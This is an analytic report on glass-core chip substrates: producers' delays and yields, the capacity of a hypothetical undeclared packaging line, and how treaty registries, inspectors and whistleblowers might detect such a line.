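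The best public evidence on yield comes from SKC, and it is unfavourable. On 28 October 2026 its finance chief told investors that Absolics aimed to reach the yield required for customer certification in the first half of 2027, according to 김 in *SKC, 유리기판 상용화 지연…내년 고객사 인증 수율 확보 목표*. The finance chief gave no percentage. Mass production needs a higher yield, and SKC plans to add and replace equipment to reach it. SKC had good reason to sound optimistic, so its admission that it has not reached even the certification yield is credible.

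Tom's Hardware cites Korean reports that put the maturity of Samsung's glass programme at 40 out of 100. That score is someone's judgement of readiness, not the percentage of Samsung's substrates that work.

### Absolics

Absolics built its plant in Georgia to be the first to mass-produce glass substrates. It planned to start in the first half of 2024, then in 2025. By early 2026 the goal had become customer approval. The Korea Herald reports that SKC later said in a filing that it could no longer give a date for mass production. TrendForce reported in May that Korean newspapers nevertheless expected production by the end of 2026.

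In July SKC told investors that a laboratory in Taiwan was testing complete packages and that results might arrive before the end of 2026. They had not arrived by the October call, and the company's new target is the first half of 2027. *SKC, 3분기 영업손실 496억원…전년比 적자폭 축소* (김) describes the product as still in reliability evaluation and yield stabilisation. TrendForce relayed a report in May that the product had entered yield stabilisation, so that work had lasted at least five months by October.

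Some of the delay comes from the ambitious design of Absolics' main product, which has capacitors and other small parts inside the glass. By the company's account, this design could reduce the height of a package from 3.9 to 1.8 mm. Absolics is also developing a core without embedded parts, which is easier to make. In May, TrendForce relayed a report that preparations to sell this simpler core might begin within the year, but in October SKC was still discussing with customers which mobile communications product to use for a proof-of-concept project. The simpler core may reach the market before the main product, but its first use would be in communications, not AI accelerators.

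### Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek

Samsung Electro-Mechanics has made samples on a pilot line in Sejong since late 2024. In July 2026 it agreed to set up a joint venture with Dongwoo Fine-Chem, a subsidiary of Japan's Sumitomo Chemical, to make the glass cores. Newspim reported that the venture, GlaSSEM, would start full operation in the second half of 2027.

Within about two months, Samsung had delayed volume production from 2027 to 2028, which it attributed to its customers' lengthy quality and reliability checks, according to 조 (2026), in *유리기판 2028년으로 밀린 삼성전기…FC-BGA는 풀가동·증설*. This is compatible with the reported failure of the prototype, since a failed test also lengthens the checks. 李 adds that equipment suppliers were first told to prepare in November 2025 and that the schedule was then postponed several times. By 李's account, construction of the line might not begin until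 the second half of 2027, and production could start later than 2028.

Samsung is still pursuing glass-core substrates. 윤 (2026) reported in November, in *삼성전기 유리기판 공급망 윤곽…레이저 LPKF, 식각 태성, 검사는 테크밸리·이노메트리*, that Samsung had chosen equipment in October for a line that will test whether volume production is practical. LPKF is to supply the laser, the Korean firm Taesung the etching equipment, and Techvalley and Innometry the inspection tools. This is consistent with the letter of intent that LPKF received in September from an unnamed Asian packaging manufacturer. Because Samsung is still buying machines to find out whether it can mass-produce the substrates, it is at least a year or two from doing so.

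LG Innotek's delay has more to do with demand. In January 2026 its chief executive, Moon Hyuk-soo, said that product development was complete but mass production still posed many problems. He also saw too little demand to fill a new factory, partly because customers had other ways to reduce warping. He moved his expected date for commercialization from 2028 to about 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *LG이노텍, 유리기판 상용화 목표 시점 연기…수요 불확실 탓* (2026).

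Samsung also has little commercial need to hurry. Its package-substrate factories ran at 89% of capacity in the first half of 2026, 조 reports, and demand for its resin substrates exceeds what it can make. The Korean delays therefore arise partly because glass does not yet work well enough and partly because resin substrates are still selling.

### Did Intel sign an agreement with Lens Technology?

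Intel never promised glass cores as early as Absolics did. In 2023, Intel announced them as part of its work towards a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. A working computer with a glass-core substrate followed in early 2025, and the bridge-in-glass sample a year later. Tom's Hardware reports that TrendForce now expects commercial use around 2030. Amkor, Intel's packaging partner, said in April 2026 that it could happen within three years. Semiconductor Engineering's account of Intel's 2026 conference papers still describes glass substrates as a future step, after packaging with silicon bridges and optical links.

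Lens Technology, the Chinese maker of cover glass for phones, disclosed a memorandum of understanding with Intel to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 24 July 2026, in *Inside Information Entering into the Memorandum of Understanding with Intel Corporation*. Some outlets reported a signed memorandum, but Tom's Hardware, citing DIGITIMES, described early talks without a firm agreement. DIGITIMES itself used the term "memorandum" a few days after the disclosure, in *China's glass substrate supply chain takes shape for AI chip packaging* (Li, 2026).

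The memorandum commits the companies to very little. It lasts one year, and its binding clauses cover only matters such as intellectual property, confidentiality and disputes. The companies "may discuss and evaluate" working together on making holes, filling them with metal and adding wiring. Engineering validation, qualification and volume production would all need a separate written agreement. In its statement, Intel calls the arrangement a "strategic collaboration" to "explore opportunities" and gives no volumes or dates. Tom's Hardware was right that the companies had not agreed to produce anything, though it was wrong if it meant that they had signed nothing.

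In its July disclosure, Lens claims only that it has pilot lines, that some potential customers have received samples, and that certain customers have moved from a preliminary proof of concept to technical testing. It also warns that the business has had no substantive effect on its results. Some later claims go much further. TrendForce's *China's Lens, BOE Advance Glass Substrates as Taiwan's Supply Chain Prepares* (2026) relays a forecast by institutional investors that the partnership could lead to mass production as early as the second half of 2027. In an August call, Lens told investors that it was developing and validating glass cores with leading chip customers in North America and South Korea, and building a dedicated plant of 30,000 square metres.

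Lens may still be a serious entrant. It told investors that it had developed its own lasers and etching recipe and could reuse more than a thousand coating machines from its existing lines. If this is accurate, a phone-glass company has much of the front end of a glass-core line without having bought it from the established suppliers. It would still have to show that the resulting cores survive soldering.

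Intel has signed a similarly tentative memorandum with the American firm 3D Glass Solutions and the state government of Odisha, India, to explore building a factory for glass-core substrates, according to LatestLY's *Odisha*. The project depends on approvals and public funding.

### Pilot lines in Japan, Taiwan and China

Of the producers with a public date, Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), a Japanese printing and electronics company, has kept to its schedule best. It opened a pilot line in Saitama in December 2025, planned to ship samples from early 2026 and still aims for mass production in its 2028 financial year. It has not yet reached the stage at which Absolics and Samsung ran into trouble, so its record so far is weak evidence that it will meet the 2028 target.

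TSMC is moving panel packaging ahead of glass cores. TrendForce expects pilot production of TSMC's panel-based method in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028, but commercial glass cores only after 2030. According to an equipment supplier cited secondhand by Tom's Hardware, TSMC is reviewing glass for its panel platform but has not committed to it.

BOE invested in a pilot line in 2024 and had a fully automated one by the first half of 2026. It is working on the process with chip designers in China and North America. Investors cited by TrendForce expect mass production in 2028 at the earliest. TPK plans to verify its core technology by the end of 2027 and start volume production in 2028. That schedule leaves almost no time for the kind of retesting that has delayed the Korean firms.

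| Producer | Dates given for volume production | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolics | First half of 2024, then 2025; now none | Package test results due in the first half of 2027 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | 2027, then 2028 | Equipment chosen for a test line after a reported failure |
| LG Innotek | 2027–2028, then about 2030 | Development complete; still working on microcracks |
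| Intel | Around 2030 (TrendForce's estimate) | Demonstration packages |
| DNP | Financial year 2028 | Pilot line open |
| TSMC | After 2030 (TrendForce's estimate) | Panel packaging comes first |
| BOE | 2028 at the earliest (investors' estimate) | Automated line; samples |
| TPK | 2028 | Pilot line; early joint samples |

SEMI (2026) also expects initial production around 2028, in selected high-performance applications. The agreement between so many forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters read the same announcements and talk to the same companies. Absolics's schedule has already slipped by at least three years. A first commercial product seems possible in 2028, most likely a small or simple one, but large volumes of AI packages seem unlikely before 2030.

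### Would the same problems stop a state?

A state that wanted accelerators for its own use would not need a customer's approval or enough orders to pay for a factory. It could choose cores with nothing embedded in them, keep its packages small and line the holes instead of filling them. It could also accept a failure rate that no cloud company would tolerate, and replace accelerators as they broke. A state could therefore make working glass-core packages earlier than the commercial dates.

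Latent defects would be the state's main problem. A panel that breaks before plating wastes little more than a blank sheet of glass, but if the core splits after assembly, the state can also lose the processor dies and every HBM stack in the package, because soldered chips are difficult to remove without damage. A state under an agreement would find those parts the hardest to replace. It would therefore have a strong reason to stress-test each substrate before use, by heating and cooling it several times and discarding it if it cracked, even if this greatly reduced its substrate yield.

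## How many AI chips could an early undeclared line package?

An undeclared line the size of BOE's pilot line could package roughly 18,000 AI accelerators a month if about half the package positions on its panels became working products. Since no producer has published its yields, anything from about 2,500 to 32,000 is plausible. The supply of processor dies and HBM would probably limit output before the glass did.

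### The capacity of two real lines

The first phase of Absolics' plant in Georgia can make 12,000 square metres of substrate a year, according to Tom's Hardware, enough for two to three million packages the size of Nvidia's H100. The Atlanta newspaper AJC puts the capacity at 48,000 "glass substrates" a year. That works out to a quarter of a square metre each, so these must be whole panels. If each panel is 510 by 515 mm, or 0.263 square metres, 12,000 square metres is about 46,000 panels a year, or 3,800 a month.

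The figure of two to three million packages depends heavily on package size. Evertiq describes Absolics' first product as about 3 inches (76 mm) square. A panel fits 36 of these, in six rows of six, which gives 1.6 million packages a year. Reaching three million would require packages about 63 mm square.

BOE's line is smaller, and English-language reports describe it confusingly. *China's BOE Rises After Kicking Off Pilot Operations* (Wang Zhen, 2026) gives the line's capacity as 1,000 "wafers" a month. BOE's own record of an August 2026 investor meeting uses the word 片, which can mean any flat piece, and calls the line panel-level. The confusion may come from a separate wafer-level platform that BOE built in 2022.

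The sheet size of 510 by 515 mm comes from a weaker source, 陳's *中國國產玻璃基板突破！華為聯合京東方、維信諾打通先進封裝關鍵環節 2027年量產*, which also claims that the line had reached stable mass production by July. BOE's July investor record contradicts that claim, stating that the company had not yet produced in volume. The size is still probably right, because it is the usual one for panel lines. A 300 mm wafer has room for only seven packages of 78 by 77 mm, so an analyst who took "wafers" literally would underestimate the line's capacity by a factor of five.

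| | Absolics, first phase | BOE pilot line |
|---|---|---|
| Stated capacity | 12,000 square metres a year | 1,000 sheets a month |
| Panels a month, at 510 by 515 mm | About 3,800 | 1,000 |
| Packages of 78 by 77 mm a month, before losses | About 137,000 | 36,000 |
| Reported investment | $300 million | 993 million yuan (about $147 million) |

Both capacities are design figures, and neither operator has shown that its line can make that many good substrates. BOE's line is the better model for an early undeclared line because it is smaller and cheaper.

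### From panels to working accelerators

This estimate assumes a line that processes 1,000 panels a month and makes packages of 78 by 77 mm, the size Intel showed in January 2026. Intel's sample had two reticles of chip area, enough for one full-reticle processor die with six or seven HBM stacks beside it. The estimate assumes one such processor and six stacks per package, together called a "set".

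The number of working accelerators is

$$N = P \times n \times y_s \times y_a \times y_r$$

where $P$ is the number of panels and $n$ the number of packages on each. The other terms are the substrate yield $y_s$, the assembly yield $y_a$ and the share that survives in service, $y_r$. The starting values are:

- **Panels:** 1,000 a month, all used for production. This is BOE's design capacity.
- **Packages per panel:** 36, in six rows of six. This follows from the dimensions, ignoring any extra margin that the factory needs for handling.
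- **Substrate yield:** 60%. This is purely illustrative.
- **Assembly yield:** 90%, also illustrative. Attaching seven parts with a 98.5% chance of success each would give this figure.
- **Survival in service:** 95% after one year, again illustrative.

The result is

$$1{,}000 \times 36 \times 0.60 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 18{,}500$$

The table changes one yield at a time. Its last column assumes that tests catch every bad substrate before the factory attaches any chips.

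| Assumption changed | Working accelerators a month | Sets of dies and memory used per 1,000 working accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,500 | 1,170 |
| Substrate yield of 20% | 6,200 | 1,170 |
| Substrate yield of 90% | 27,700 | 1,170 |
| Assembly yield of 70% | 14,400 | 1,500 |
| Assembly yield of 99% | 20,300 | 1,060 |
| Survival of 50% | 9,700 | 2,220 |
| Survival of 99% | 19,200 | 1,120 |

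The line would produce about 2,500 working accelerators a month if all three yields were at their low values, and nearly 32,000 if all three were at their high values.

A new line would also spend time on trials. If half its panels went to trials, every output figure in the table would halve. If the substrate yield started at 20% and rose steadily to 60% over the first year, the line would make about 148,000 working accelerators in that year instead of 222,000.

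### Why the timing of a failure matters

Substrate yield has the largest effect on output in the table and none on the use of scarce parts, but only because the tests are assumed to be perfect. Suppose instead that they catch a share $c$ of the flawed substrates, and that the rest fail after the factory has attached the chips. The number of sets used for each working accelerator is then

$$\frac{y_s + (1-y_s)(1-c)}{y_s \, y_a \, y_r}$$

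With perfect tests, the line uses about 1,170 sets to make 1,000 working accelerators. If the tests catch none of the flaws, it uses about 1,950 sets to make the same number from the same substrates, destroying another 780 processors and 4,680 HBM stacks.

A state with a fixed stock of parts would end up with fewer accelerators if its tests missed defects in the glass substrates. From 10,000 sets of parts, it would get about 8,550 accelerators if the tests caught all of these defects and about 5,130 if they caught none. Each missed defect wastes parts that the state can't easily replace, whereas rejecting a substrate before assembly wastes only glass.

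The tests therefore have to catch a larger share of flawed substrates when the yield is low. At a substrate yield of 60%, they must catch at least 92.5% of them to keep the extra use of dies and memory below 5%. At a yield of 90%, catching 55% would be enough, because far fewer substrates would be flawed.

Stress-testing every substrate before assembly would help, even if it destroyed some good ones. If the tests caught every flaw but also ruined a quarter of the sound substrates, output would fall to about 13,900 accelerators a month, and 1,170 sets would still be needed per 1,000 accelerators. The lost glass would be cheap by comparison. Each of a panel's 36 positions costs less than $100 before the build-up layers, based on the price 魏 reports as an industry rumour for a panel with finished copper-filled holes. The main danger is that repeated heating can lengthen small cracks without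 breaking the glass, so a harsh test could cause some of the failures it is meant to prevent.

According to BOE's August record, 20-layer samples passed 1,000 temperature cycles, humidity tests, and storage at high and low temperatures. The record does not give the number of samples, so the results are weak evidence of how many flaws would go undetected in regular production. 聯合新聞網 reports that BOE's chairman, Chen Yanshun, said the substrates must also run in servers with processors attached, and that this work has begun. Those trials should reveal more about latent defects if BOE reports the failures.

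### Would a state choose glass?

A state's greater tolerance for failures is the strongest reason to think it might use an immature process, but that tolerance has limits. Suppose it ran 10,000 accelerators together on one training job and replaced each one that broke. If 95% survived a year, one would fail about every 17 hours, and the operators could manage by saving their progress regularly and keeping spares ready. If only 50% survived, one would fail about every 75 minutes, and the job might spend much of its time restarting. Spares can make up for a moderately unreliable product, but each spare uses another processor and six more memory stacks.

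Civilian industry would also give the state a plausible reason to own the equipment. Yicai's *Chinese Display Panel Makers Explore Glass Substrates Business* (2026) reports that panel makers are considering glass substrates because growth in displays is slowing. One of them, Tianma, is working on samples but is still at an early research stage. Tom's Hardware's *BOE reportedly mulls producing glass substrates for China's CPUs* points out that American export controls add another incentive by keeping foreign competitors away from Chinese chip designers. TrendForce counted 18 Chinese companies in the glass-core market in August 2026.

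This cover has limits because BOE describes its target product as substrates for large computing chips, which would give inspectors an obvious reason to ask about its customers. 陳 reports that BOE sent samples to Huawei's chip subsidiary for tests with Ascend AI processors and HBM, though neither company has announced a partnership. Civilian cover would work better for under-reporting a line's output than for denying that the line has anything to do with AI.

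Ordinary resin substrates offer much the same cover with fewer technical problems. Factories already make them for personal computers, servers and communications equipment. According to van Eisden and colleagues, resin replaced ceramic when substrates grew larger and needed more connections, which made ceramic too expensive. Manufacturers have since had decades to find and fix resin's faults. A state that already had a resin-substrate factory could divert some of its output without buying a laser for processing glass or learning to handle brittle panels.

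Manufacturers disagree about how urgently they need glass. SEMI reports that Japanese companies with strong businesses in advanced resin substrates tend to treat glass as one of several options. They are cautious partly because they want to protect those businesses, but they also know better than most how much further resin substrates can be improved.

A state willing to pay more could return to ceramic. According to 聯合新聞網, the ceramic aluminium nitride is stronger than glass and conducts heat about 170 times as well. Ceramic is difficult to polish and drill accurately over a large area, but a silicon interposer on top would carry the finest wiring. Glass is therefore one of several ways a state could obtain substrates, and probably not the easiest.

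The supply of dies and memory is a more basic constraint. At the starting yields, the line would use 21,600 sets of dies and memory a month, or about 259,000 a year. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese producers could make enough HBM for 600,000 accelerators in 2026, and the line would use 43% of that. A secret stockpile of 100,000 HBM stacks would last a little over three weeks.

A state that diverted 5% of the HBM supply could assemble 30,000 packages a year, of which about 25,700 would work. It would need 2,500 substrates a month. At a substrate yield of 60%, these would require only 116 glass panels a month, or 12% of the capacity of BOE's pilot line. An existing resin factory could also supply the substrates. A larger glass line would not increase output unless the state obtained more HBM.

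So a state with access to resin substrates would probably not choose glass today. It might if inspectors watched resin factories closely but ignored display plants, or if it had processors and memory designed for a package too large for resin.

### At what package size does glass become worthwhile?

The answer depends mainly on warping. 聯合新聞網's figures for 300 mm panels, 50 to 200 micrometres of bow with glass and 200 to 500 with resin, allow a rough estimate for smaller packages. If a substrate bends with the same curvature all over, its bow grows with the square of its length:

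$$b(L) = b_{300}\left(\frac{L}{300\ \text{mm}}\right)^2$$

Larger packages also have a lower yield because, if defects fall randomly on the panel, a larger area is more likely to contain one. The table starts from the illustrative 60% yield for a 78 by 77 mm package and reduces it as the area grows. It keeps assembly yield at 90% and survival at 95%, which is generous, since larger packages hold more chips.

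| Package size | Packages per panel | Glass-substrate yield | Working packages from 1,000 panels | Bow with resin | Bow with glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 by 77 mm | 36 | 60% | 18,500 | 14–34 µm | 3–14 µm |
| 100 by 100 mm | 25 | 43% | 9,100 | 22–56 µm | 6–22 µm |
| 120 by 120 mm | 16 | 29% | 4,000 | 32–80 µm | 8–32 µm |
| 150 by 150 mm | 9 | 15% | 1,100 | 50–125 µm | 13–50 µm |
| 240 by 240 mm | 4 | 0.7% | 25 | 128–320 µm | 32–128 µm |

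Assuming assembly can tolerate a bow of 50 micrometres, half the usual distance between solder bumps, resin substrates would start to cause trouble between 95 and 150 mm, and glass ones between 150 and 300 mm. Clamps and stiffening frames can hold a substrate flatter, while attached chips can bend it further. Still, the estimate fits what producers are doing. BOE has delivered 24-layer glass-core samples larger than 100 by 100 mm, according to DIGITIMES's *BOE's 24-layer glass substrates reach AI chip packaging trials* (2026).

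Nvidia's Rubin Ultra may be a better test of the practical size limit for resin cores. Its silicon and memory cover an estimated 7,470 square millimetres, or about nine reticles, so the substrate below should be larger. If the chips cover half of the substrate, it would be about 122 mm on each side. If Nvidia sells that package in volume on a resin core, the limit must be higher than the bottom of the estimated range.

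Early glass lines would have their worst yields in the largest packages, which most need glass. At 240 mm, the example line would make only 25 working packages a month. Each could hold nearly ten times as much silicon as the smallest package in the table, but the line would still package far less silicon in total. A state could avoid the problem by spreading its processors over several smaller packages, although the connections between packages would be slower. Package size alone would therefore force it to use glass only if it could not redesign its accelerators.

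### When could the balance change?

Commercial production would make glass more attractive to a state by providing working recipes, experienced engineers and equipment tested on real products. According to 聯合新聞網, BOE's decision to invest in volume production depends on whether demand and yield are high enough. BOE hopes to meet these conditions by the first half of 2027, preferably in the first quarter. Yield had improved noticeably between July and September but was still too low.

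BOE would then have to build another factory line, as it confirmed in an October reply reported in 每日经济新闻's *公司的玻璃基板量产是否需要投入新产线？* (2026). BOE's pilot line took about two years to go from investment to automated operation. At the same pace, a line approved in early 2027 would be ready in 2029.

Demand from Nvidia could speed up the development of glass-core substrates. 聯合新聞網 cites Korean reports that Nvidia wants substrate makers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to finish developing them within two years, and that it might adopt them before 2028. That date looks optimistic given the producers' record of delays, but an order from Nvidia would give them a much stronger reason to solve the remaining problems.

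Before 2028, glass looks like a poor choice for a state that can get resin substrates. From about 2028 to 2030, it could become reasonable for a state whose companies already run a commercial glass line, especially for packages more than 100 mm across. After 2030, a state might choose glass simply because its newest processors and memory have designs that need it. Producers would first have to make large glass packages in volume with few latent defects, which none has yet shown it can do.

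## Would a treaty's tool registry cover a glass-core line, and how could a hidden one be found?

No tool registry for AI chips exists, and no government has agreed to create one. Researchers have proposed agreements that might include one, but their passages on chip production deal mostly with wafer factories, lithography machines and memory. Those passages mention packaging only in general terms and name no laser, etching bath or plating line for glass. Whether a registry would cover a glass-core line therefore depends on lists that nobody has written yet.

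### What the proposals would monitor

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a registry. It defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment" as equipment used to "fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips". It gives lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and advanced packaging as examples, and leaves the complete list to an annex.

A bonder that attaches HBM to a processor clearly meets this definition. A laser that makes holes in glass is a harder case, because it makes a part that another factory may later use to package a chip. The definition also depends on what the owner does with the machine. A laser that had been making sensor parts would come under the treaty once it started making cores for accelerators, even if nobody moved or modified it.

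Under Article VI of the draft, the treaty's technical body would monitor plants that make, or could make, AI chips "and relevant hardware". Monitoring would run from the fabrication of processor dies and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly. If inspectors could not monitor a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips. BOE's pilot line, which makes substrates for large computing chips, would probably count as a maker of relevant hardware, but the annex would have to settle this.

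The drafters would have good reason to keep the equipment list short. Selling a listed machine, even between two treaty members, would need the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. If the list included ordinary copper-plating lines, a German firm could not sell one to a circuit-board maker in Malaysia until the United States and China had both agreed.

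Adding a machine to the equipment list later could also be slow. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training runs or chip clusters for up to thirty days, but could not do this for the equipment list. China could also veto the listing of lasers for drilling glass, which Chinese companies sell.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, proposes registering production facilities instead of machines. Governments would choose the facilities by studying current bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Glass cores are not a bottleneck today because no AI chip depends on them, so the list would omit glass-core facilities until somebody revised it. The paper also proposes that intelligence agencies track raw materials and components, but rates this as only moderately feasible, partly because the materials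 may not be specific enough to AI.

Other researchers concentrate on the same few suppliers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls for checks at every point in the supply chain where they would have a large effect, and names ASML and TSMC as the main points. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes watching for new chip factories and restricting advanced lithography machines and silicon wafers, but its measures for chip manufacturing do not include packaging. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on how data centres use thousands of chips over several months, though it also calls for ruling out hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips.

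Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including most of these. Six would track chips during production and three would inspect chip factories, but only two would control exports of chip-making equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten treat packaging as a chokepoint because TSMC dominates it. They think tracking manufacturing equipment will become more useful as smaller numbers of chips become dangerous.

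### What American export rules list

American export rules are the nearest working model for a registry, because they break "chip-making equipment" into entries that an exporter can apply to a particular machine. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department added controls on 24 types of wafer-processing equipment, covering etching, deposition, lithography, ion implantation, annealing, measurement, inspection and cleaning. None of the entries is for drilling glass, plating copper onto large panels or laminating build-up film.

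The American rules also restrict unlisted equipment bound for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. But they generally exempt later steps such as packaging if these do not change the chip's technology level. A seller of glass-drilling lasers may still need a licence if the buyer is on the American blacklist.

The department's December 2024 rule sets a performance limit for HBM. It covers memory stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes a second on roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 per square millimetre, well above the limit. The limit applies whatever substrate the stack is later mounted on.

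In January 2025 the department began requiring chip factories to presume that any logic die made with a process of about 16 nanometres or finer is a restricted AI processor. One way to overcome the presumption is for a packaging company on an approved list to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors; Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. The rule does not distinguish between glass and resin substrates. A hidden packaging line would not be on the approved list, so a chip factory that followed the rule would have no easy way to send it advanced dies.

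Export rules apply mainly when goods cross a border, which is a large weakness in a model for a treaty registry. A Chinese company that buys a laser from Han's Laser, which is also Chinese, imports nothing. A registry would also have to cover domestic sales and machines that companies build for themselves.

### Four ways to write a registry

A treaty could register particular machines, the functions they perform, the factories that own them or the packages those factories produce. The table compares how each option would deal with a glass-core line. The last column is a rough guess, since none of the proposals includes a count of the display, optics and sensor plants that a registry would affect.

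| What the parties register | What it would catch | What it would miss | Burden on display, optics and sensor plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named machines | Purchases of listed models | New models, home-built machines, bought-in cores | Small: perhaps dozens of sites |
| Machine functions | Any tool that makes fine holes in glass | Bought-in cores, resin substrates | Large: perhaps hundreds of sites |
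| Facilities | Converted or expanded lines at known plants | Sites that the state never declares | Small, unless they also make packaging parts |
| Finished packages | Any accelerator without a record | Accelerators that inspectors never see | None |

A list of named machines is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to avoid. It could include LPKF's lasers for large panels, but a buyer could buy from one of the Chinese makers or choose a new model with a different name. Lens Technology says it has developed its own lasers, so it might never buy a listed machine.

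Describing tools by what they do closes most of these gaps. An entry might cover any machine that can make holes less than 150 micrometres wide through glass at least 100 micrometres thick, on sheets 300 mm or more across. The thickness limit has to be that low to include glass interposers, which replace more of the monitored silicon steps than glass cores do. But this entry would also cover machines at plants that make holes in glass for borderless screens, biosensors and optical parts.

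Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with a similar problem by restricting equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material, which leaves most general-purpose machines alone. The same wording would work badly for glass because LPKF sells one model for both chip packaging and sensors, so the machine's owner could plausibly argue that it wasn't especially designed for AI chips.

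A narrower rule could require a declaration only from sites that have both a hole-making tool and the equipment to plate copper and add build-up layers. Most display and optics plants would then have nothing to declare. But a state could drill the glass at a display plant and plate it elsewhere. A month's supply of 1,000 panels weighs about half a tonne, so one van could carry it between the sites.

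Bonders are a better target than glass tools, since every package design needs one. The registry would have to include fairly ordinary bonders, because listing only those accurate to 1 micrometre would miss machines that are good enough. If pads are 25 micrometres wide, a chip placed 5 micrometres off still covers four-fifths of each pad's width, and molten solder tends to pull the chip into line. Including less accurate bonders would also cover many plants that assemble chips for phones, cars and cameras, though few display or optics plants.

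A treaty that registers facilities does not have to describe every tool. Owners would declare any factory that makes package substrates or assembles advanced chips, whatever material it uses. Inspectors would then look for undeclared machines, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes for chip factories. The workload seems manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. If a treaty covered 500 packaging sites and each visit took a week, about ten full-time teams could visit every site once a year.

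A facility list makes a hidden plant easier to act on once somebody finds it, although the list cannot reveal a plant that a state leaves off. Failing to declare the plant would already be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove that it had packaged AI chips.

Registering finished packages would mean giving each accelerator an identity and recording where it goes. Inspectors who found an unrecorded accelerator would know that something had escaped monitoring, whether its core was glass or resin. They could also cut it open to see how it was built, and the shape of the holes in a glass core might indicate which laser process the maker had used. But a state would presumably keep unrecorded accelerators away from inspectors, so this design depends on somebody finding the data centre that houses them.

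Of the four, the facility list looks like the best basis for a treaty, with bonders as the main machines to track. Adding a functional entry for glass-drilling tools would be useful if glass packages reach volume production. Before then, most of the resulting declarations would come from companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### Glass, acid and lasers

A registry depends on honest declarations, so inspectors would also need ways to find undeclared lines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests monitoring what chip factories buy, but a glass-core line uses little glass. A line that processes 1,000 panels a month uses about 263 square metres, which is the area of about 27 of the 2.94 by 3.37 metre sheets that the largest display factories process.

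The acid would be just as hard to notice. If the etching bath removes 30 micrometres from each face of a panel, the weight of glass it dissolves is

$$2 \times 0.263\ \text{m}^2 \times 30\ \mu\text{m} \times 2{,}500\ \text{kg/m}^3 \approx 39\ \text{g}$$

Dissolving silicon dioxide takes at least twice its weight in hydrofluoric acid, so etching 1,000 panels a month takes at least 79 kg of acid. A real bath might use several times as much, because operators replace the acid before it is exhausted. A display factory would need the same minimum amount to thin just 53 square metres of screen glass by 0.3 mm. Inspectors therefore couldn't use customs records for acid to find a line inside a display factory, and a state could use sodium hydroxide instead of the acid.

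Waste, like other signs, is more informative if inspectors know what kind of plant they are looking at. Treating 79 kg of hydrofluoric acid with lime leaves about 150 kg of calcium fluoride. That would be unremarkable at a display factory, but resin substrates have no glass sheet to etch, so a large amount of fluoride at a plant that makes them would need explaining.

| Sign | Where it would be unusual | Where it would be normal |
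|---|---|---|
| Fluoride waste | Circuit-board or resin-substrate plant | Display or glass plant |
| Glass-drilling laser | Circuit-board plant | Sensor, optics or display plant |
| Thick copper plating and build-up film | Display or glass plant | Resin-substrate plant |
| Bonders together with HBM | Almost anywhere else | Declared packaging plant |

Only the last sign points to AI chips. The others show at most that a plant is metallizing glass, which it might be doing for communications parts or co-packaged optics.

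Laser servicing could help reveal a hidden line because so few people do it. The seller's engineers install the machine, replace worn parts and see what size of panel the owner is processing. A treaty could require sellers to report these visits. A state could respond by training its own technicians or stocking spare parts, and a pilot line with one or two lasers would not need many of either. The reports would be most useful in a country that imports its lasers and least useful in China.

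A short calculation shows how many signs inspectors would need. Suppose that one in every 1,000 candidate plants hides a packaging line, and that a particular sign appears at 80% of hidden lines but also at 10% of innocent plants. Each such sign multiplies the odds by eight:

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ signs} = \frac{1}{999} \times 8^k$$

If a plant shows one sign, the chance that it hides a line is still below 1%. Two signs raise the chance to 6%, and three to 34%. These figures assume that the signs are independent, which they often would not be. A display plant that has a glass laser for innocent reasons probably buys etchant for innocent reasons too. Inspectors would therefore need several signs from different sources to have good grounds for demanding a visit.

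Investigators might also find a hidden line through financial records, for example if a display company had paid for plating lines it did not seem to need. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that bank secrecy and poor cooperation between countries limit financial intelligence. A state could also pay for the equipment through a company with a real business in glass.

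Satellites would be little help in finding a hidden packaging line, because it can occupy part of an existing factory and has no distinctive exterior feature like the cooling towers of a large data centre. Satellite images might show a new building, but not what kind of substrate was being made inside.

### Would somebody talk?

People may be the best source of information about a hidden line. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say how well they work depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

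If each of $N$ insiders has a chance $q$ of reporting the line in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

If 200 people know what the line is for and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it each year, the chance of a report is about 18% in one year and 45% over three years. If 10,000 people knew, as they might in a complete chip industry, a report within a year would be almost certain. These figures are only illustrative. A state would choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talked, which could make each person's chance of reporting much smaller, and it could tell most workers that the substrates were for ordinary servers.

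The difference in numbers matters for Scher and Thiergart's claim that "covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. This is convincing for the entire supply chain, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, one company makes the lithography machines, and a state would need large numbers of specialists whom other governments could watch.

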